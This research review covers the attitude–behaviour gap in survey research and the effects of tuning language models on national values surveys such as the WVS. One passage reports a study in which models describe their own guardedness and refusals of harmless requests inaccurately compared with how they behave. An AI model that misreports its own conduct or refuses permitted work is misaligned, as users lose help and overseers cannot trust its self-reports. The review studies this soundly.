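A survey answer can be sincere, well translated and comparable across countries and still be a poor guide to what the respondent does. Someone who calls bribery unjustifiable may still pay a bribe. Psychologists and sociologists have argued since the 1930s about how closely stated attitudes match conduct. The closeness of that match affects what a model tuned on a country's distribution of survey answers can be said to have learned.

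### LaPiere's hotels

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, but only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to all of them, asking whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

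The study has several weaknesses, which Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues review in their handbook chapter *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, as Dillehay pointed out in 1973. The letter also asked what the business would do, so it measured an intention rather than an attitude towards Chinese people. Nearly half of the businesses never replied.

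Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that the contradiction was only apparent. Turning away a well-mannered couple at the desk is harder than refusing an unnamed group by post, so a mildly prejudiced manager would refuse the group but accept the couple, and both responses would reflect the same moderate prejudice. A 2012 study of bed-and-breakfasts found a similar pattern. Owners declined or ignored emailed honeymoon requests more often when the sender appeared to be a man in a same-sex relationship, but a different sample of owners accepted every request by telephone.

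Campbell's explanation doesn't cover every case. In one experiment, some people agreed to give money to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical but declined when the payment was real. Their attitudes to giving were as favourable as those of people who agreed both times, although Campbell's explanation predicts less favourable ones.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread LaPiere. In their view, he treated a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, found a discrepancy between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures, and was questioning the validity of questionnaires.

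### When attitudes predict behaviour

By the late 1960s, researchers had compared attitudes with observed behaviour in at least 45 studies. Allan Wicker reviewed them in 1969, reported correlations "rarely above .30", and doubted that people had stable attitudes.

Later reviews were more favourable. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and future behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues list other meta-analyses with averages from 0.36 to 0.51. If half of a population favours something and half does it, a correlation of r means that a share of (1 + r) / 2 of those in favour do it. At 0.38 this is 69%, compared with 31% of those not in favour. The attitude helps to predict the behaviour, but nearly a third of each group acts against its stated view.

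Wicker found a weak link between attitudes and behaviour largely because the studies he reviewed compared a general attitude with one particular act. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility requires measures of attitude and behaviour to concern the same action, target, context and time. A general attitude can still predict behaviour well if researchers count many relevant acts.

| Attitude measured | Behaviour measured | Correlation |
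|---|---|---|
| Towards a group or object, in eight studies | One act | 0.13 |
| Towards the act itself, in the same eight studies | The same act | 0.54 |
| Towards religion | Total over 100 religious acts | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Towards breastfeeding, late in pregnancy | How the mother fed the baby in its first six weeks | 0.67 |
| Towards exercising three times a week for a fortnight | Having done so | 0.53 |

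Most WVS items on morality measure general attitudes. For example, respondents judge whether divorce is justifiable in general, not in a particular marriage. By the compatibility principle, their answers should only weakly predict whether they would leave their own spouse, and better predict their conduct across many family matters. PLURAL makes the less reliable inference, from general attitudes to specific cases, because a language model uses general answers to write advice about one worker and one strike.

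Some attitudes also predict behaviour better than others. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, all on newly formed attitudes. These attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall. People recalled an attitude more easily if they had direct experience of its object. In an earlier puzzle experiment, participants' attitudes correlated above 0.5 with what they later chose to do if they had tried the puzzles, and about 0.2 if they had only seen descriptions and examples that were already solved.

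Opinions also predict actions better when people have a personal stake in the issue. Students' views on a proposed graduation exam correlated at 0.60 to 0.74 with single acts of protest among those it would affect most, and at 0.24 to 0.42 among those it would affect least. Opinions that respondents make up during an interview have none of these advantages. If people in one country know an institution from experience and people in another know only its name, identical answers will predict conduct better in the first country.

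### The attitudinal fallacy

In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan revived LaPiere's complaint. They named the "attitudinal fallacy", the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it elsewhere. They argued that people's conduct takes shape through interaction in particular settings, while surveys and interviews collect statements from isolated individuals. They recommended ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods watching people in their ordinary lives.

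Stephen Vaisey replied that the attitudinal fallacy is itself a fallacy, since attitudes often predict behaviour and an ethnographer's observations in one setting may also fail to hold in another. Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler argued that interviews can reveal how people see themselves and what they aspire to, which an observer may never witness.

The meta-analyses support Vaisey, since a correlation near 0.4 between what people say and what they do is too large to dismiss. But they also support a narrower version of the complaint that words are a poor guide to conduct, because general statements predict single acts least well. Lamont and Swidler's point matters for survey tuning. A developer who wants a model to represent people's aspirations needs to know what they say, because even an exact record of their conduct would leave some of those aspirations out.

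### Trust games, wallets and votes

Few researchers have compared survey answers with behavior across many countries, and trust is the best-studied case. Edward Glaeser and colleagues tested the usual survey questions about trust on Harvard students in 2000. One student could send up to $15 to another, the experimenters doubled the money, and the second student decided how much to return. Students' answers about trusting other people were a poor guide to how much they sent and a better guide to how much they returned, so the questions seemed to measure trustworthiness more than trust.

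Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin compared answers to the WVS trust item with results from trust games that researchers had run around the world. National answers correlated with the amounts people sent, but not with the amounts they returned. A question can thus fail as a measure of individual students and still provide some information about national averages, as with the scores that Hofstede built from IBM questionnaires.

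In a 2019 field study, Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries, then counted how many recipients emailed the owner. The rate ranged from about 14% in China to about 76% in Switzerland. In most countries, people were more likely to report a wallet that held money, and the average rates were 51% with money and 40% without. The team later found that the national rates were strongly correlated with survey measures of general trust and morality.

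The surveys and the wallet experiment therefore ranked countries in roughly the same order, but behaviour needs interpreting as much as survey answers do. When Chinese researchers repeated the experiment in China, the share of people who sent an email was again low, but many more had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. The researchers argued that emailing a stranger is one culture's way of being honest.

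Survey questions can predict real choices well when researchers design them for it. Armin Falk and colleagues tested many questions about risk, patience, trust and generosity on students who also made choices with real money. The questions that best predicted those choices became the basis of a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. In a 2015 study, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared survey answers with real votes in Swiss municipalities that used to decide by secret ballot which immigrants could become citizens. Voters there had received a leaflet describing each applicant. When the researchers asked people to choose between pairs of invented applicants, the effect of a characteristic such as country of origin on the answers came within about 2 percentage points, on average, of its effect in the real votes.

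Both successes fit the compatibility principle. The Swiss respondents judged the same kind of person, on the same information, for the same purpose as the voters had. WVS respondents instead say whether they would like to have immigrants as neighbours, and nobody has to act on that answer. The Swiss result also concerns the effect of each characteristic. A survey could estimate those effects correctly and still misjudge the overall share of applicants voters would reject, and a model tuned on a national distribution learns that overall share.

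A whole country's practice and opinion can also seem to contradict each other. Most Brazilians tell interviewers that abortion is morally wrong, and it is illegal there in most circumstances. Yet a 2016 survey of literate women in Brazilian towns and cities, who answered by secret ballot, found that nearly one in five had had an abortion by the age of 40. These findings don't prove hypocrisy, because even if 70% of people disapproved, all of the women who had had abortions could come from the other 30%. Some of these women probably did disapprove and saw no other option, but the two figures can't show how many.

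### Professed ideals or actual practice

If people's survey answers differ from what they do, a developer has to decide which of the two a model should match. For some uses, the model's purpose determines the choice. A model that forecasts turnout or vaccine uptake should match what people do, while one that pretests questionnaires should match what they say.

What people do is often a worse target for an assistant than what they say. Ajzen and colleagues report that between 26% and 57% of people who intend to use condoms, go for cancer screening or exercise fail to do so. They may forget, lose their nerve or lack the money. An assistant that copied their behavior would tell a woman who asks about screening that people like her usually don't go. Advice based on her stated intention would be closer to what she would want. Behavior under constraint is an even poorer guide, since a father who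 pays a bribe to get his child into hospital has hardly shown that he values bribery.

People claim some ideals only to impress the interviewer. A respondent can also call both honesty and family loyalty very important without having to choose between them, whereas behavior shows which one people choose when the two conflict. If people in some country praise impartial hiring but regularly hire their cousins, an assistant tuned on the praise may advise a young manager to hire impartially without warning that this would offend the whole family.

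Surveys and evidence of behavior can correct each other, but even when they agree, they don't determine what an assistant should do. Suppose most parents in a country approve of hitting disobedient children and most of them do it. A model could match both the opinion and the practice exactly, and its developer would still have to decide whether it should advise a parent to hit a child. That decision depends on children's interests and what an assistant owes its users, which can't be determined by measuring parents' opinions and behavior.

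### Values in concrete situations

What people say they would do in a particular situation is a third kind of evidence, between questionnaire answers and observed conduct. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected it from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, at least 150 from each, to create a dataset called Re³Culture. Participants first completed two standard questionnaires, one of which uses 21 portraits to measure Schwartz's basic values. They then picked questions that someone might plausibly ask a chatbot, using only those they rated at least 4 for realism, distinctiveness and importance to their culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values and wrote the reply they thought right.

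The researchers tested whether a person's questionnaire profile ranked these values in the same order as the person did in the concrete case. For any two values, the profile got the order right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The person's own profile did better than those of people with very different profiles, so it carried some information, but very little.

This is partly because priorities depend on the subject. In the table, a higher number means that participants gave the value more weight, averaged over the four societies.

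| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices | 0.115 | 0.361 |

A single score for conformity would be wrong for at least one of these topics. If an assistant learned from a questionnaire that its users value conformity highly, it might recommend conformity to a student choosing a career, even though these participants gave it about a third of the weight they gave self-direction on that topic.

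The 53% probably understates the link somewhat. A language model matched the values that participants had selected to Schwartz's ten, and its mistakes would pull the figure towards 50%, as would unreliable questionnaire answers. The test also concerned individuals, and a country's average profile might predict its average priorities better, just as national trust answers did better than individual ones. The concrete answers are still words rather than actions, written for a study by volunteers who were not a representative sample.

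Even a full reply may not reveal the value behind it. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about whether information is accurate, and the Chinese participant about social harm and public order. A model trained only on their shared conclusion couldn't predict which of them would also support censoring an accurate but alarming report.

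Yao and colleagues also asked participants to answer twice, once for themselves and once for what their community expects. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When language models simulated the participants, their answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values in nearly all the cultures tested. A developer who replaces human respondents with simulated ones may therefore learn what people think their community expects rather than what they value themselves.

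Developers can observe which of two replies a user prefers and might learn from that instead of from surveys, but these choices are mostly about something other than values. Yao and colleagues checked this using conversations about values or controversial subjects in PRISM, an earlier collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Only 11.4% of users' explanations for a choice mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

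### A model's answers and its conduct

The gap between self-description and behavior may be even wider in language models than in people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models from 17 developers 300 items about their own habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding warnings nobody asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers were consistent and formed five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample.

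Human and model raters agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings averaged only 0.09, and could easily be zero. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although models that called themselves verbose did not reliably write longer replies.

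The estimates are rough because the study used only 25 models, some of them closely related, and 20 different requests. Noise in the human ratings also lowers any correlation with them, but correcting for it left the correlations for four of the five traits near zero. Contreras measured caution and wordiness, not cultural values, and did not train any model. Some evidence points the other way. According to Contreras, Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompting a model to take on a personality changed both its questionnaire scores and the text it wrote afterwards.

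The effect of survey tuning on a model's behaviour is therefore an open question for each model and method. Training on option letters could even change a model's advice in ways that the survey score doesn't measure. PLURAL trains on advice itself, but its automated test relied on a language model's ratings, and Contreras's results are a reason to use human raters as well. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings and at only 0.18 with people's. If a developer checked a tuned model's questionnaire answers only against another model's judgement, the two could agree while users from the country saw no change.

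## What happens when a model is trained on flawed answers

Developers rarely have a second measurement of a country's values to check a survey against, so training treats every error in the answers as information about the country. Training also introduces errors that would occur even if the survey were perfect.

### Artefacts that look like national character

An artefact is a pattern in the data that comes from the way researchers collected them. The KL loss that Cao and colleagues used can't separate artefacts from values, as its slope shows. For each answer option, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score z is

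slope = P_model − P_human

Training adjusts each option's score to lower the loss, so the score rises whenever the model gives that option less probability than the survey percentage, regardless of how that percentage came about.

In the invented item from the section on sampling, 40.5% of the population agree. Oversampling towns raised the figure to 51%, and dropping the "don't know" answers raised it to 64%. A model that gave the correct 40.5% would have a slope of 0.405 − 0.64 = −0.235 for "agree" and a loss of 0.11, and training would push its answer up towards 64%. Some of this 23.5-point gap arises only because dropping the "don't know" answers changes the denominator. If 20% of the whole population had no opinion, 40.5 / 80 = 51% of those with an opinion would agree, so the target would still be 13 points too high.

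Suppose a second country has the same opinions as the first, but its sample is balanced and everyone answers. Its training target is 40.5% agreement. A model trained on both countries learns that naming the first one raises agreement by 23.5 points, which looks like a cultural difference. Real survey results also differ between countries for reasons other than opinion. Myanmar's team left out four regions, the Vietnamese questionnaire of 2001 apparently asked about "the role of the military", New Zealanders answered by post, and people in mainland China tend to avoid the ends of scales. The model sees the effects of each alongside the country's name, so it can learn them as traits of that country.

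Some artefacts also carry over to questions outside the training data. Respondents' habit of choosing middle options, unlike a mistranslation of one item, affects many questions. A model can learn this pattern from 150 questions and score better on new ones by predicting it. A higher score on unseen questions therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about a country's values.

### What a classifier can tell from survey answers

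Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the answers behind PLURAL differ between countries. They took 100 respondents each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple statistical model to predict a person's country from their answers. The model was right for 89.4% of people it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing. They concluded that people from different countries "exhibit distinct values".

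The result shows that the answers differ, but not why. The classifier received each answer option as a separate yes/no variable, so it could use how a person tends to answer on a scale as well as their opinions. Suppose people in two countries hold the same opinions on 100 unrelated questions, but those in one country choose an end of the scale on 50% of the questions and those in the other on 35%. Counting extreme answers would then identify a person's country about 94% of the time. If individuals also varied around their national figure, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the accuracy would fall to about 75%, compared with 50% by chance.

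Agarwal and colleagues repeated the check on advice that language models had written from the answers, and the classifier was right 78.0% of the time. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the dispreferred reply from the preferred one. The subtraction removes details that both replies share, such as a local place name, but not an artefact that determined which reply was preferred.

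Existing data allow a stricter test, because ten countries took part in both the WVS and the EVS. If a classifier could distinguish Germans in one survey from Germans in the other, it would have to be using differences in method or in who took part, since both samples are meant to represent the same population. This test would miss artefacts common to both surveys, such as a shared response style. To detect those, researchers could train a classifier only on how often each person chose extremes, midpoints and "don't know", and see how close it came to the 89.4%.

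### Errors from the data and errors from training

A model's total error on an item is the sum of the error it inherits from the survey and the error that training adds:

model − population = (survey − population) + (model − survey)

For the invented item, with 40.5% in the population and 64% in the training data, three models could have these errors:

| Share the model gives to "agree" | Inherited error (points) | Added error (points) | Total error (points) |
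|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5% | +23.5 | −23.5 | 0 |
| 64% | +23.5 | 0 | +23.5 |
| 90% | +23.5 | +26 | +49.5 |

A researcher who scores the models against the survey measures only the error they add to it, and so would rank the model that gives 64% above the one that gives the correct 40.5%. Perfect data would remove the error the models inherit from the survey, but not the tendencies that make them add their own.

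### How training narrows the spread of answers

*The Limits of Simulated Societies*, by Rojin Ziaei, measures one added error. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from WVS Wave 7, covering 12 countries and six questions that the survey-tuned models had not trained on. For each pair, the models received a profile of about 60 words, including the respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and predicted the respondent's answer.

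Ziaei then calculated dispersion retention, the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as the human ones. The table tracks this ratio for Llama 3.1 70B through post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Tulu 3 is a series of assistants built from that model.

| Model | Exact answers predicted | Retention, all countries | Retention, five Western countries | Retention, seven other countries |
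|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after general preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The same model after survey tuning | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Half the spread disappeared at the first post-training stage, before any survey tuning, and the gap between Western and other countries opened then too. Survey tuning raised accuracy and reduced the spread further. The resulting model was the most accurate of the 16 that Ziaei tested, but its retention ranged from 0.87 for Great Britain to 0.11 for Nigeria. Its accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, and giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2% with no spread.

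The survey-tuned Tulu answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, while Kenyans averaged 3.44. The model simulated Kenyan answers poorly, though few developers would want an assistant to answer differently.

Much of the loss from survey tuning probably comes from DPO itself. Ziaei paired each respondent's real answer, as the preferred one, with a different answer that someone else had given. If people with the same profile split 60–40 between A and B, then A is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when

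β × [Δ(A) − Δ(B)] = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

With β at 0.05, as in this study, the difference between the two Δ has to reach 8.1, which multiplies the odds of A over B by more than 3,000. A model that began at 50–50 between A and B would end up choosing A more than 99.9% of the time. Training on Ziaei's pairs made only one pass through the data and probably stopped well short of this, but it pushed the model in that direction, and would have done so even if every survey answer were accurate.

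Ziaei instead argues that the usual training loss drives a model towards the average answer of people with the same profile. Squared error does this, but the ordinary supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces the whole 60–40 split. The results for the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B match this better than Ziaei's explanation. Supervised survey tuning lowered its retention only from 0.73 to 0.68, while DPO lowered it to 0.62.

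The way researchers collect a model's answers can also hide the spread it has learned. A model that has learned a 60–40 split but always gives its most probable answer will say A every time. Ziaei tested for this by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model gives its less probable answers, from 0 to 1. Retention rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 for Tulu and from 0.62 to 0.65 for the DPO version of Qwen, so the models' probabilities had become concentrated. Ziaei didn't repeat the test on the supervised version or try temperatures above 1.

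Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, didn't restore the spread either. One version of the reward was meant to reflect the human distribution, and scored each answer in proportion to how many of the country's respondents had given it. In the 60–40 example, A would score 1 and B 0.67, so a model that matched the split would average 0.87, while one that always said A would average 1. As Ziaei acknowledges, this reward favours always giving the most common answer, and Qwen's retention fell to 0.21. Because the reward was badly designed for preserving spread, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't do so.

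Two other remedies partly helped. Sending 5% of the questions to an untuned model raised retention from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out data, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. Some of that extra spread may be mistakes, since the untuned model predicted only 39% of answers correctly. Asking GPT-4o to state a distribution and then drawing answers from it raised retention from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too much spread, and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

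A retention of 1 isn't the right goal for every use. Best guesses based on a short profile vary less than people's answers, because the profile leaves most of the variation unexplained. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser would have an average retention of 0.31. The survey-tuned Tulu fell below the perfect guesser's figure for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed even differences that the profiles could have predicted. Part of the spread in people's answers is also noise. In the earlier example of an item with a reliability of 0.64, the standard deviation was 2 for the values and 2.5 for the answers, so a model that matched the spread of the values would have a retention of 0.8. Ziaei treated the WVS answers as correct, and six questions are too few to show how much of the missing spread reflected real disagreement.

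### Fewer differences between countries

Tuning a model on survey answers can also make its answers for different countries more alike. *Aligned but Flattened* reports that supervised training on answers from 14 countries brought six models' answers closer to those of matching human respondents, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But diversity, the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries, fell. It ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before tuning and from 3.9 to 10.0 after tuning on all 14 countries, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents. The human figure includes ordinary disagreement as well as cultural difference, since two people from the same country also answer differently.

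The tuned models gave the most common human answer more often than people do, but they weren't simply copying majorities. About 54% of respondents said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", while nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that this answer was a safe middle position, but by their own figures "somewhat" was both more common and closer to the average respondent. They also picked respondents for the training data so that the answers varied, so the data may not have matched the true national shares.

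*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that survey data alone can homogenise cultures. The researchers trained a separate version of a model on each of ten cultures' WVS answers, then had every version identify offensive posts from all ten cultures. For each culture, they divided the score of its own version on its posts by the best score any version achieved on them. They then averaged the results, so 1 would mean that no version outperformed a culture's own on its posts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.76, Gemma 0.81 and Qwen 0.92. However, the test concerns offensive language rather than values.

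Training on WVS answers also changed Llama's scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects such as mathematics and biology. Its average fell from 45.4 to 42.8, although Adilazuarda and colleagues describe the change as an improvement. The base version's average fell from 35.1 to 33.6, and its results varied widely, with 19.7 after training on Turkish answers and 48.7 after training on Bangladeshi ones. Opinions about religion or work shouldn't affect what a model knows about biology, so part of the change may reflect how well it follows the test's instructions. Training can improve that ability too, since the share of unusable replies to the offensiveness task fell from 21% to 11% afterward.

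Neither problem is inevitable. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the same Llama model on PLURAL's conversations for Brazil, its MMLU accuracy went from 63.2% to 63.7%. Supervised training on the same data kept 23% of the differences between countries after one pass and 30% after two, compared with 18% after DPO, so the data contained differences that DPO did not transfer. But nothing makes training discard artefacts before values, so keeping more of the differences would also keep more of the artefacts.

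### Right percentages, wrong combinations

National distributions of answers to each question don't show how one person's answers fit together. Suppose half of a country supports higher taxes and half thinks religion is very important. These could be the same people or two entirely separate groups. Each item is split 50–50 in both cases, so a model that matched those splits would have a KL loss of zero even if it got the combination wrong. A campaign that used the model to find out how many religious people support higher taxes could conclude that all of them do when none do.

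Mistral, which nearly matched the American averages (see the section on national scores), had this mismatch although nobody had tuned it on surveys. Libovický found it in all four models he tested, with every prompting method. Closer average answers tended to go with worse correlations, but only weakly (−0.39).

His results don't show how survey tuning affects these correlations, but training on percentages for one item at a time, however accurate, gives a model no information for correcting them. Training on individuals' whole questionnaires could provide that information. PLURAL gives the language model all of a person's answers within a group of related questions, but its examples don't combine answers from different groups.

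### Evidence that tuning still helps

Despite these losses, survey tuning brings models closer to human answers. Cao and colleagues report improvement on both JS similarity, which ignores the order of the answer options, and Wasserstein distance, which accounts for it. In Ziaei's study, Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55 for Tulu and from 1.01 to 0.73 for Qwen with DPO. The spread of answers shrank, but the tuned models had moved closer to the right place on the scale. Llama before any post-training had the lowest distance, 0.52, so Tulu's survey tuning only recovered most of what earlier training had lost.

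These scores all use the WVS as the standard, so they can't reveal errors the model inherited from it. PLURAL's human judges provide a more independent check, and they mostly preferred the tuned model's replies to the untuned model's. A mistranslated item or an unbalanced sample wouldn't make a reply seem more Indian to an Indian judge, so this preference is evidence that the model learned more than artefacts. In India and Brazil, judges also compared the tuned model with one trained on replies that people from their country had chosen directly. They preferred PLURAL's version with probability 0.57, and the difference from 0.5 could be due to chance. Because the judges only chose between two replies, their preferences can show that tuning moved a model in the right direction, but not whether it moved the model too far.

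## Whether the case for matching national distributions survives

Indian and Japanese judges preferred the replies of models tuned on PLURAL to those of an untuned model, so survey tuning can improve a model even when the answers behind it contain errors. Whether developers ought to make a model match a country's distribution is a further question. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

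1. Moral premise: an assistant should reflect the values of the people it serves.
2. Measurement premise: national survey distributions measure those values.
3. Transfer premise: training on the distributions carries the values into the assistant's behaviour.

The conclusion is that developers should train assistants to match the distributions.

Most of the problems in this literature count against the measurement premise. Samples miss people, translations change questions, respondents invent or hide opinions, and the same number can stand for different values in different countries. The transfer premise is weakened because models lose spread in training and because their questionnaire answers differ from their conduct. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a median rank correlation of 0.04, across 14 comparisons, between the value profiles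 from a model's questionnaire answers and from the same model's free-text responses to situations.

A developer could accept every criticism of the WVS and still believe that an assistant in Brazil should reflect Brazilian values, because that moral belief doesn't depend on the quality of the survey data. But the belief alone doesn't justify matching a national distribution, because an assistant talks to one person at a time. If 70% of a country hold a view and 30% hold the opposite, an assistant that draws its answers from this distribution agrees with a randomly chosen user 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). One that always gives the majority view agrees 70% of the time, and one that first asks what the user thinks could do better than either. Matching the proportions makes sense only if the assistant's answers as a whole are supposed to represent the country.

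Agarwal and colleagues credit Sorensen and colleagues with distinguishing the aim of matching distributions from showing users a range of views and from letting them steer a model towards particular values. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models on human value distributions, but acknowledges that the other two aims may be equally valuable in other settings.

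### An error budget

The error sizes in this table come from the studies discussed in earlier sections. They are in different units, so they can't be added up. Many come from countries or topics where researchers expected problems, so they probably overstate the error on a typical item.

| Problem | Size | Source | Most affected | Correction and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and coverage | 16–17% of respondents would have to switch answers to reconcile two surveys of one country | Glas and Kostenko | Algeria, Kuwait, Lebanon; items that divide cities and villages | Weighting, which lowers precision and can't restore people whom nobody could select |
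| Translation | 34–90 points in the worst known cases | Kurzman | Vietnam, Iran, Albania; items on political systems | Reading local questionnaires, which takes speakers of every language |
| Opinions formed on the spot | 20–25 points more "don't know" when interviewers offer it | Schuman and Presser | Unfamiliar laws and institutions; the evidence is mostly American | Offering the option to half the sample, which loses some real opinions |
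| Reference groups | Country explains 4% of the variation in ratings of the same invented person | Mõttus and colleagues | Self-descriptions, and perhaps the importance of God | Vignettes, which lengthen interviews and which Wave 7 lacks |
| Cautious answers | Usually under 10 points, but 14 for support of authoritarian governments | Blair and colleagues | Trust in the government in authoritarian states | List experiments, which need about 14 times as many people for equal precision |
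| Response style | The top option drew 15% of answers in Germany and 36% in Greece | van Herk | Rating scales; Greece, Japan, India, Malaysia | Statistical adjustment, which may erase real conviction |
| Non-invariance | Intercepts deviated in 37–55% of countries | Sokolov | Items on democracy; homosexuality in Muslim-majority countries | Dropping items, which removes topics on which countries differ |
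| Words and conduct | Average correlation of 0.38 | Kraus | General moral judgements | Asking about specific situations, which few countries' data do |

A developer can't use this table to find the total error on a particular answer, such as the Nigerian answer about divorce. The table does show that the 2.8-point sampling margin for 1,200 people, the only error that surveys routinely publish, is smaller than most of the other errors that researchers have measured in percentage points.

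### When the defences hold

Agarwal and colleagues argue that no better worldwide data exist than the WVS and EVS. They mainly compare these surveys with two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. PRISM covers 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants come from the United States and Britain. Community Alignment covers five countries, three of them outside the West. New data are also hard to gather. When Agarwal and colleagues looked for judges on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, they could not find enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. The lack of better data is a good reason to choose the WVS and EVS for worldwide work, but a weaker reason to tune a model to them, because the best available figure for an item can still be further from the truth than the model's own answer.

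Another defence is that an untuned model is already skewed, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the cultural map fell in its self-expression half. But skew alone doesn't settle the matter. If training moves a model all the way to the survey figure, the error that remains is the survey's, so tuning helps on an item only when

|survey − population| < |untuned model − population|

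In the invented item from earlier sections, 40.5% of the population agree, but the figure in the training data is 64%. Tuning would cut the error of a model that starts at 80% from 39.5 points to 23.5, but raise the error of a model that starts at 50% from 9.5 points to 23.5. The defence is therefore strongest for countries far from the models' starting position. In some of these countries, such as the Muslim-majority ones in Sokolov's tests, the survey items also compare poorly with those elsewhere.

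Defenders can also say that many differences between countries exceed the likely error. If each national figure is off by at most 10 points, any gap of more than 20 points keeps its direction. Differences on religion are probably large enough. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found that asking GPT-5.4 how someone from a given country would answer moved its answers furthest towards the human ones on religious questions. The gains were large for Arabic-speaking countries and India, but only 0.010 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Britain, Canada and the United States, because there was less difference to capture.

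Tuning a model to surveys requires the right percentages as well as the right direction, and the percentages can be hard to interpret. In the same study, GPT-5.4 failed to predict China's well-above-average trust in institutions. List experiments suggest that part of the Chinese figure comes from respondents answering cautiously, so a developer who treated the failure as the model's mistake and trained it towards the survey might teach it to reproduce that caution.

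The last defence is that errors may cancel over many items. If the error on each of k items has a standard deviation of s, and the errors on any two items have a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

If s is 10 points and there are 100 items, the error in the average is 1 point when the item errors are independent. If ρ is 0.2, it is 4.6 points, and adding more items can't bring it below about 4.5. Survey errors are unlikely to be independent. Where most people condemn homosexuality, fear of disapproval and a habit of choosing extremes both push answers towards 1 on the "justifiable" card, and they do the same for other acts that most people there condemn. Having too many urban respondents would probably push answers the other way, but the errors would cancel exactly only by chance. Cancelling also helps only people who use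 the average, so a user who asks about divorce still gets the error on that item.

### The validity each use needs

Simulating a survey depends least on the survey's validity, because the model has to reproduce the answers, errors included. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that general-purpose models fail to reproduce survey results reliably, above all for under-represented groups, and that tuning improved the match to demographic groups and the prediction of opinions by 10–20%. The case for matching is good for this purpose, but *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) cautions that survey data go out of date, so a model calibrated on one wave may need recalibrating on the next.

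Simulation may not require a model that adopts the country's answers as its own. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* measured how far GPT-5.4's answers lay from the human ones before and after each kind of prompt:

| Prompt | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| "I am from" the country | 0.343 | 0.336 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.343 | 0.270 |

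Prediction worked best for three of the four models. *Speak vs. Know* similarly finds that the percentages a model gives for a population can favour a different option from the one the same model picks when answering for itself. A developer could use a model's information about a country without changing how the model behaves.

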